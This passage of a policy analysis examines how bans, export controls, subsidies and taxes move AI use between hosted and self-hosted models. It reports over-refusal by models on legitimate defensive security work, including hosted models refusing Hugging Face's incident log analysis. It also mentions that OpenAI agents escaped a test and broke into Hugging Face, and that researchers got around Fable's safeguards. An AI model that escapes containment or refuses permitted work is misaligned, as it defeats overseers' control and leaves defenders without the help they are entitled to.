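Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy's block on ChatGPT. They used hourly records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on traffic over Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant increase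 in the use of tools for getting around blocks.

Those tools would have taken most people back to ChatGPT itself, so the study measures evasion of the ban, not movement to another deployment channel. People had little alternative in spring 2023, because the models they could run at home were much weaker than ChatGPT. Users facing a similar order today would have far better alternatives, so the Italian result is a poor guide to how many would now self-host.

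The effect on productivity is also less certain than the first result suggests. In a later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Some users who lost access may therefore have had no reason to look for a substitute.

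OpenAI's block on API traffic from China was a company decision, not a government ban. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but developers there reached the API anyway, often through intermediaries. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. Microsoft said its Azure service, which sold OpenAI's models from data centers outside mainland China, would not change. Eligible companies could therefore keep using the same closed models through Azure.

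The Chinese AI companies Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered customers free tokens or help moving software to their models. The offers show that the companies expected customers to switch, but not how many did. Many of the alternatives were also hosted services, so a customer who accepted an offer could change suppliers and keep using an API.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's order against Anthropic was more abrupt. It arrived on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order under export control law, according to the law firm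 Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so the order cut off Americans too. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and users got Fable back on July 1. A group of US organizations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

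The order came after the Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says it later gave the same problems to weaker models, and many of them found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a successor to Moonshot's open-weight K2. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order took away a monitored service without removing the ability that had worried the government.

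Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organized the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models couldn't do defensive security research. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals feared, but it doesn't measure any loss of security.

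### What traffic data shows about the suspension

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on yage.ai, is the most direct attempt to measure what users did. It used daily OpenRouter data to calculate each company's share of the text that users sent to models. The table below combines the figures for four of the Chinese companies.

| Share of OpenRouter input tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
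|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Total tokens | About 24 trillion | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | 32 trillion |

After the week of the suspension, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points and GLM's rose by 6.7. The four other Chinese companies together lost 8.5 points, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, so the combined share of all five Chinese companies fell slightly, from 67.6 to 65.8 percent. The article concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Market shares can't show which customers moved where, but these figures fit a switch to GLM from other Chinese models at least as well as a switch from Anthropic.

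Z.ai also announced a new model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, four days after the suspension, and published its weights the next day. The days before the announcement offer a rough test, because use of the existing GLM-5.1 should have risen then if people who had lost Fable were turning to GLM. Instead, it fell from an average of 63 billion tokens a day in early June to 42 billion on Saturday, June 13, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new version. This suggests that the new release was the main cause of the increase. But GLM-5.1 may have been too weak to replace Fable, in which case the suspension could still have increased use of GLM-5.2.

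The article's numbers also need some correction. At 63 billion tokens a day, GLM-5.1 alone would have had about 1.8 percent of traffic in the first week, not zero. The weekly figures match the daily ones only if they leave out GLM-5.1, and that omission exaggerates GLM's growth. The eight companies' shares add up to nearly 100 percent in the first two weeks but only 95 percent in the last, so the article may not have counted smaller companies consistently.

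The estimated loss also depends on the starting point. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 percent between the week of the suspension and the last week of June, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, but it was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out. If Anthropic had kept its share from the week before Fable came out, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week of June, which implies a shortfall of about 8 percent. Using its higher share from launch week instead gives a shortfall of 15 percent. Both estimates include the effects of everything else that happened that month, and the real loss could be larger if Fable would have kept attracting customers.

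The loss may have been small because Fable had been available for only three days, too little time for companies to build it deeply into their products. *Quantitative Analysis* attributes this explanation to the research firm Forrester. Customers could also return to Opus 4.8 without changing suppliers, though some probably went to OpenAI, whose share rose by 1.6 points.

None of this traffic was self-hosted. Even if every token that Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, customers would have moved from a closed hosted model to an open-weight model running on a provider's machines. The data do not show whether the suspension led anyone to run a model privately.

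### Claims that users were getting around the restrictions

The government also limited the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organizations. Forkast, a technology news site, wrote that companies were "routing around" such limits. It cited Chinese models' 46.4 percent share of OpenRouter's tokens, compared with 35.7 percent for American models.

A high share at one moment can't show what caused it. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), a snapshot from April 14, found that Chinese companies with open-weight models already had more than half of the nine largest vendors' tokens two months before the government suspended Fable. The two figures count different sets of companies, so they don't show that the Chinese share fell, but they also give no sign that it jumped after the restrictions.

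Fortune (2026) attributes the growth to price and performance instead, and says companies chose Chinese models for one kind of work at a time. In August, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost $5. Price alone can't fully explain the growth, because Tunguz (2025) found that open models were already 10 to 100 times cheaper in December 2025, when their share had been mostly steady at 22 to 25 percent for a year. Low prices and better models together fit the timing best. The restrictions may have added to the growth, but these figures don't show by how much.

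### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines in July 2026 while investigating the AI agents that had broken into its systems. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributes the switch to refusals by hosted models.

The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading closed models through their commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then switched to a self-hosted model, GLM-5.2, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems. The company calls this a "second benefit", though it could have been reason enough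 to self-host from the start.

The disclosure didn't name the closed models, but Hugging Face identified them in a later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models "refused a large part of that work," so they did some of it before the team gave up on them.

These refusals came from a company's safeguards, not directly from a law, but the government's June order had influenced those safeguards. The classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable back online flagged harmless programming requests more often, although Fable's filters had been broad from the start. The order didn't target Opus, however, and there is no public test of whether the log analysis would have been allowed before June.

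Supporters of open models drew broad conclusions from the case. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission." David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired defense and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks was already a critic of Anthropic. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure. The company said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

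Delangue also argued that attackers ignore safeguards, so defenders need equally unrestricted tools. Many attackers probably choose models without safeguards. But the attackers in this case were OpenAI's own agents, which included an internal prototype and had escaped from a test. The restrictions on Anthropic's customers did not affect what those agents could do. The case clearly shows that safeguards can slow a defender down, but it provides little evidence about whether removing them would help defenders more than criminals.

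### How often safeguards block defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, looked for the same problem in 2,390 requests from a national US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The refusal rates were 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model in the study.

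| Task or wording | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |
| Request contains words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Request contains no such words | 11.2% |

Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's log analysis, but the models in the study never refused that task. The logs may explain the difference, since Hugging Face's were full of working attack code. The study's refusal rates can't be applied to 2026 models, because the models it tested date from 2024 and had none of Fable's newer filters.

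The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorized and 11.6 percent of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed that statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the statement itself seems to have caused most of the difference. Some suspicion is reasonable, because criminals can also claim to be authorized. The better solution is for the provider to verify customers' identities outside the conversation.

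Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which began with Opus 4.7. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) recounts that in April, Claude refused to help him look for patterns in a programming tool's settings, and the error message included an invitation to apply to the program. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers a verified path for incident responders. The program's existence conflicts with her claim, though she may have meant that it didn't yet meet their needs. By the fall, its basic tier explicitly covered incident response and malware analysis, according to an Anthropic support page.

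In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't say whether it had applied for verification. Applying during an attack is little use, since approval may take longer than the team can wait. Providers could reduce the problem by verifying hospitals, utilities and software platforms in advance. Otherwise, the organizations most likely to be ready are those with the machines and staff to run a large model themselves, such as Hugging Face.

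A defender who switches to self-hosting does not defeat a rule meant to protect the public, because the defender's use is harmless either way. But the defender loses time during the attack and has to keep machines available to run the model.

### Losing access and paying more

Most safety duties make a hosted service slightly more expensive, while a suspension makes it unavailable. Lisk's estimates implied that a 10 percent price rise on every closed model would reduce their use by a little over 1 percent. A suspension affects everyone who was using the model, and its effect depends on whether they wait for it to return or use something else. In Italy, many seem to have found a way to use ChatGPT again. When Fable went offline, Anthropic's customers could still use Opus.

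The response to a ban is therefore a poor forecast of the response to a rule that adds a few cents to the price of a million tokens. Even with the Fable suspension and a new competitor arriving in the same week, Anthropic lost fairly little traffic.

A safeguard that burdens users very little on average can still effectively cut off a few of them. If a filter blocks a team's log, the service has stopped working for that team, and the team may leave. To find such users, a regulator would need separate refusal rates for professions such as incident responders, biologists and chemists.

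How long an interruption lasts also affects the choice of channel. Few companies would buy machines to get through an 18-day suspension, since a third-party host can supply a substitute within hours, but they could still pay for a backup if they feared another suspension. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes advice from technology companies to keep models from several providers ready, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that companies consider export controls when they choose a supplier. If customers followed this advice, the suspension may have created spare capacity in other channels, which would show up in traffic data only after the next interruption.

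## Compute subsidies, taxes and chip export rules

Governments also influence how AI reaches users by changing the price of computing and who may buy it. Subsidies for hardware favor people who run models themselves, while credits for API use favor hosted services. US export controls have kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but until November 2026 those companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. Their response is some of the best available evidence that restricting one option but not the other can move AI work from one place to another.

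### Cheaper machines or cheaper tokens

In the earlier break-even example, an API costs $3 per million tokens, and self-hosting costs $20,000 a month plus $0.50 per million tokens. Self-hosting is cheaper above 8,000 million tokens a month. If the government pays half the fixed cost, this break-even volume falls to 4,000 million. If it instead pays 20 percent of API bills, the API costs users $2.40 per million tokens and the break-even volume rises to about 10,526 million.

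A company that uses 6 billion tokens a month would pay $18,000 for the API or $23,000 to host the model itself. The machine subsidy cuts the hosting cost to $13,000, so the company switches to self-hosting. The government then spends $10,000 a month to save the company $5,000, and the other $5,000 covers the extra cost of self-hosting. That may be worthwhile if self-hosting has some other benefit, such as keeping patient records private.

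Many API credits are a fixed amount rather than a percentage discount. A $5,000 monthly credit raises the break-even volume to 10,000 million tokens, as would a duty of the same size on self-hosters. Once heavy users have spent the credit, they pay the full $3 per million tokens, so the credit affects whether they choose the API or self-hosting more than how much they use.

Cheaper machines do less to draw users away from a third-party host. Even at half the fixed cost, self-hosting breaks even with a host that charges $1 only at 20 billion tokens. If hosts can get the same subsidy, they may cut their prices too, and the subsidy would then favor self-hosting even less.

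### Who keeps the benefit

The user who receives a subsidy may not keep all of it. If a subsidy covers a whole market, sellers can raise their prices, and how much they do so depends on how fast supply can grow. For a small subsidy in a competitive market, the share that reaches users is roughly

supply response / (supply response + demand response)

where each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. If the demand response is 1 and the supply response is 0.5, as it might be in a chip shortage, users keep a third of the money. If data centers can expand easily and the supply response is 4, users keep 80 percent.

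A compute subsidy for a few hundred start-ups is too small to raise GPU prices, so the start-ups keep nearly all of its value. A large program benefits cloud companies first, but if they compete hard and chips are scarce, much of the money goes to the chip seller. Credits for a closed model are different because one company sets the price. In the game-theoretic model by Xu and colleagues, a usage subsidy could lead a developer to charge more and publish less.

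### Public computing programs

Most large public programs pay for machines or for time on them. The table gives their terms as announced between 2024 and early 2026.

| Program | Support | Who can use it | Condition on release | Channel it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai vouchers | 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for using models | Companies in the city | No general requirement | Computing vouchers favor running a model, model vouchers favor hosted services |
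| Power discounts in Chinese provinces | Up to half of the electricity bill | Data centers with Chinese chips | None | Hosted services |
| EU AI Factories | Free supercomputer time | Start-ups and small companies with innovation projects | No general requirement | Little effect, since the time is mainly for training |
| IndiaAI Mission | Up to 40 percent of GPU rental | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | No general requirement | Self-hosting on rented machines |
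| South Korea's sovereign model project | About 530 billion won in total | Teams the government selects | Teams published weights | Open-weight models |
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Computing time and API credits | US researchers and educators | No requirement to publish weights | Both |

Shanghai's vouchers, announced in July 2025, are unusual because they subsidize both self-hosting and API use. Shenzhen offered to pay up to half of a company's contract for training compute, or 60 percent for a start-up, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. In 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly introduced electricity discounts, which excluded data centers that ran Nvidia chips. Chinese chips generally use more electricity for the same work, so the discounts remove one reason not to buy them and benefit Chinese chipmakers as well as hosts.

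By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 AI Factories, public supercomputing centers with staff who help companies. One of their access schemes offers up to 50,000 GPU hours, or roughly 70 GPUs for a month. That is enough for a start-up to adapt a model, but the grant is too short to serve customers for years. The start-up can keep the model's weights private.

An earlier EU competition, the 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge, gave four companies €1 million and 8 million GPU hours, and expected them to publish either their research or their models under an open license for non-commercial use. A model released under such a license would meet this condition but would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

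India's government approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. The program collects bids from cloud companies before it pays the subsidy, which makes it harder for them to keep the money by raising their prices. By late 2025 it offered more than 38,000 GPUs at an average of about 65 rupees an hour. At that price, running an eight-GPU server all month would cost about $4,300, cheap enough to make self-hosting attractive to a medium-sized user. This part of the program doesn't help users who prefer a closed model.

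South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national AI models, and all five published the weights of their first models. In January 2026 it dropped two of them. One, led by the internet company Naver, had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the government wanted models built from scratch. The project therefore rewards new open-weight models but not cheaper adaptations of existing ones, even though adaptation is one of the main benefits of open weights.

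When the US pilot began in January 2024, Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its cloud and OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for its models. Such credits cost the seller less than their face value and may create loyal customers. Separate funding supports open models directly. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised the nonprofit Ai2 $75 million, and Nvidia promised it $77 million, to build models with published weights, data and code. Nvidia can expect some return on its share, because anyone who runs those models needs chips.

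A program's size is a poor measure of its effect. Many recipients would have rented GPUs anyway, and a start-up that trained a model on free machines may still sell it only through an API. Administrators of programs that turn away applicants could measure the effect by comparing what companies just above and just below the cutoff released and where they ran their models.

### Taxes that differ by channel

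Most US states with large data center industries exempt the equipment from sales tax if the owner invests enough. Virginia's standard terms were at least $150 million in investment and 50 new jobs when the state's legislative audit commission reviewed the exemption in 2024. The exemption was worth $928 million in fiscal year 2023. A cloud company that meets the terms pays no sales tax on a $400,000 server, while a hospital in northern Virginia that puts the same server in its basement pays about $24,000. The exemption therefore favors API-served models, whether open or closed. But the hospital can avoid the tax if it rents space in a qualifying data center, so the exemption depends more on the size of the facility than on whether the model is self-hosted.

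The commission also estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Other states offer similar exemptions, so most of the data centers would probably have been built there instead. The estimate is about where companies build data centers, and it doesn't show that anyone gave up self-hosting for a hosted service.

Chicago's tax works in the other direction. The city taxes leases of personal property, and it treats a customer's use of a provider's computers as a lease. It raised the rate from 9 to 11 percent in 2025 and to 15 percent in 2026. The tax probably applies to most AI services, and where it does, a $3 API costs $3.45. If self-hosting were untaxed, the break-even volume would fall from 8,000 to about 6,780 million tokens. But a company that rents its own servers also pays the lease tax, and one that buys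 them pays sales tax of about 10 percent. If machines account for $12,000 of the $20,000 fixed cost, the break-even volume is about 7,390 million tokens for rented machines and 7,190 million for bought ones. A regulator that looked only at the cloud tax would therefore overestimate the gap between the two channels.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a July 2026 bill by Senator Mark Warner that would tie data center tax benefits to efficiency and sustainability standards. Another bill would make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. These measures address electricity use and local nuisance rather than AI safety. Companies that host models in data centers would bear most of the cost, and a company running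 a model on one server in its office probably wouldn't notice.

### Rewards for publishing weights

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes rewarding AI companies that publish model weights with protection from antitrust penalties, which would cost the government almost nothing. The leading American AI companies want to cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models by Chinese rivals. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so the companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor, a guarantee that such cooperation won't lead to penalties. Under the proposal, any company that used the safe harbor would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

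The schedule matters because developers don't want to build products on a model series that may end without warning. The Manhattan Institute argues that irregular American releases are a main reason developers choose Chinese models. In the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 percent. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of the Chinese models had one of two standard permissive licenses, compared with 29 percent of the American ones.

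This offer could be worth much more to a large developer than the EU's paperwork exemption, because distillation threatens its main product. The developer would also give up more. Qiu and colleagues' game suggests that the reward needed to open a model rises with the model's quality, so companies would probably publish the oldest model that counted as "capable." The effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "capable" and how long a company could wait before publishing. Rivals could learn from a published model that was too close to the company's best one without distilling anything through an API, while developers would keep using Qwen if the published model were too old.

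The independent evaluation addresses the main safety objection to subsidizing open weights because it takes place before the weights are released, which can't be undone. A company whose model fails would need to keep its safe harbor, or it would have an incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. The legal protection would also have to be narrow, because companies that meet to discuss attackers could easily start discussing prices or release dates, and higher API prices would offset some of what users gained from the open models.

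A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 aims to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This information could change how much users value a model without changing its price. The bill distinguishes models by country of origin, not by whether they are self-hosted or API-served, so its warnings would need to separate risks that depend on the host from risks in the weights.

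The risk of insecure code comes from a model's weights, so a company can't avoid it by self-hosting the model, though it can test the code before using it. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government.

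### Buying chips and renting them

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US export rules required a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operated. The rules were much less clear about renting. An October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't specify whether that included a data center that rented computing power to one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had earlier advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

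The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. By then Washington had also tightened controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then steadily moved training to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia, people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). DeepSeek was an exception, reportedly because it had enough Nvidia chips in China from before the bans, though The Information later reported that it also used thousands of smuggled ones.

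ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company founded in late 2023, shows how large these rentals became. In February 2025, Aolani began leasing servers with Nvidia H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, to add about 36,000 of the newer B200 chips for more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then had only about $100 million of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance could not legally have bought those B200 chips for use in China. Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design."

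Estimates of how much computing China rents abroad are rough. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of this overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Based on known owners and tenants, Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. The share would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

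Some of this would have happened without export controls. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and would need some foreign data centers anyway. Singapore also stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022, which sent investors across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. But neither fact explains why Chinese companies would train their main models abroad, or why they did more of it after the H20 controls tightened. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rules moved some training overseas, but only weak evidence of how much.

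The move left the United States with only some of the control it wanted. Rented chips remained in countries where American officials had some influence, and an operator could cut off a tenant. But the tenant could still take the trained weights and publish them. Kimi K3 drew wider attention to this problem in summer 2026, and by August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

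### The interim rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. The rule was due to take effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It requires exporters of advanced chips to get a license if they know the chips will go to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other restricted countries. BIS will decide on each application individually.

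The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would have about 108 times the limit.

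These numbers matter most for training. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimate for Kimi K3, and the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Training would take a little over a year on 757 H100s, just under the limit, or about four days on ByteDance's planned cluster if it were equally efficient. Without a license, Chinese companies can therefore still train small models abroad, but training a leading one there would be very slow.

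Serving a finished model is harder to restrict, because a company could rent a few hundred chips in each of several countries and have each cluster answer different users. But the rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that sites can count as linked if they balance workloads or copy data as a single system. A large API service usually does both. To avoid having the clusters counted together, the company would have to run them separately, which would waste capacity when one was busy and another idle.

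| How a company from China gets computing | Treatment under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Rents more than the threshold abroad | License needed |
| Rents less than the threshold abroad | No license under the new control, but an older one may apply if the company uses more than half of the data center |
| Rents abroad only to rank or recommend products or content | Exempt if the exporter reports it |
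| Rents from a data center in the United States | Not covered |
| Publishes weights for a foreign host to serve to its own foreign customers | Apparently not covered |

The fourth row follows from export law. A chip installed in Virginia hasn't left the country, so the rule doesn't apply to someone who rents it from Beijing. Some of the work now done in Malaysia could therefore move to the United States, where the government can at least monitor the provider more easily.

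The rule puts much of the burden on data center operators. An exporter must find out who uses the data center and who owns those customers, and must presume a violation if the operator won't say. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a Singaporean company can't rent chips and train a model on ByteDance's behalf. Operators that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Operators that installed their chips legally years ago aren't exempt, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer.

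BIS also says its 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. On this reading, a data center that Aolani ran mainly for ByteDance would have needed a license from the start, although Nvidia had called such clouds legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud computing, but Congress hasn't passed it.

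### Side effects on local hosts and open weights

A second part of the rule could change which deployment channels people use in countries that have no dispute with the United States. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use, because BIS thinks the chips may go on to China. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A Brazilian hospital that wants to run an open-weight model on its own new H100s therefore has to wait for a license, while Amazon can receive the same chips without one at its São Paulo data center and sell the hospital tokens. The rule favors American hosted services over local hosts and self-hosting, even when the use is harmless.

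The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to sell API access abroad, which gives them more reason to publish weights. Moonshot may struggle to rent enough chips to serve foreign customers itself, but an American host can serve Kimi K3 on its own chips and pay Moonshot for a license. Such a host doesn't seem to be providing computing "to or for" a Chinese company, though the license payments might lead a cautious lawyer to question this. The rule could apply if the host served customers in China. Developers with less computing will also train fewer strong models. The rule may therefore lead Chinese companies to publish the weights of a larger share of their models, but those models may be weaker.

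On November 12, Reuters cited three unnamed people in reporting that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before the US tightened its rules (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Comparing October with December would therefore mix the effect of the rule with the rush to avoid it.

Malaysia has the most to lose. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent, or 123.5 billion ringgit, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. Guesses about the rule's effects, made within days of it, differed. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but hadn't left. A former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia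 might never open. He said operators may have contracted early for large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, because the profit from locking in the price could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

Garcia Herrero lists better signs to watch, including GPU rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals for Chinese tenants and whether American cloud companies take over the space. If they do, the data centers would stay busy with different tenants. Chinese companies can't easily replace the capacity at home, because the Huawei and Cambricon chips she compares perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100.

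### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would add

The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on chip sales into law, so a later administration couldn't remove them by itself. According to Lawfare, the January 2026 version gave Congress oversight of sales in two tiers, with the first covering chips such as Nvidia's H200. The Trump administration had just made H200 sales to China easier through a January rule that allowed licenses case by case, though it also required applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 sales to China.

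The Korea Times reports in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the White House added provisions on overseas data centers to the chip export bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed on December 3 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century but still has to pass this one.

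Accounts of the bill's strength differ, possibly because they are based on different drafts. Eastland reports that for at least 18 months it would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Either version would give the government firmer legal ground than the interim rule does, because Congress would have addressed remote access directly. A permanent ban would also end the case-by-case licenses that BIS can now grant.

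The same package also includes the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have location tracking or an inventory system. Tracking could help against smuggling, but it doesn't address renting, because a customer in Beijing can use chips that never leave a data center in Johor. Only the operator's customer records would show who is using the chips.

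A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that all three bills would backfire. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears the same would happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

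The satellite case is a reasonable warning about the long term, since buyers who change suppliers may not come back. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence against these bills. It covers sales inside China, where Nvidia already couldn't sell its best chips and some local governments subsidize electricity for data centers that use domestic chips. It doesn't show that customers in Malaysia or Brazil are switching. But they have a new reason to switch, because a Huawei server needs no American license, and a local host that can't get Nvidia chips in time may accept slower ones.

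## Dividing duties among developers, hosts and self-hosting users

For years, US export controls covered buying chips but did not clearly cover renting them, and Chinese companies rented chips during that time. Safety duties can leave similar gaps between a model's developer, the companies that host it and the people who run it themselves. A legislature that wants to cover all three groups can write the duties in four main ways, and most laws combine them.

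| Design | Who has to prove what | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | Everyone who supplies or runs the model proves they took the same steps | Small users pay most per request, and some steps are impossible once the weights are public |
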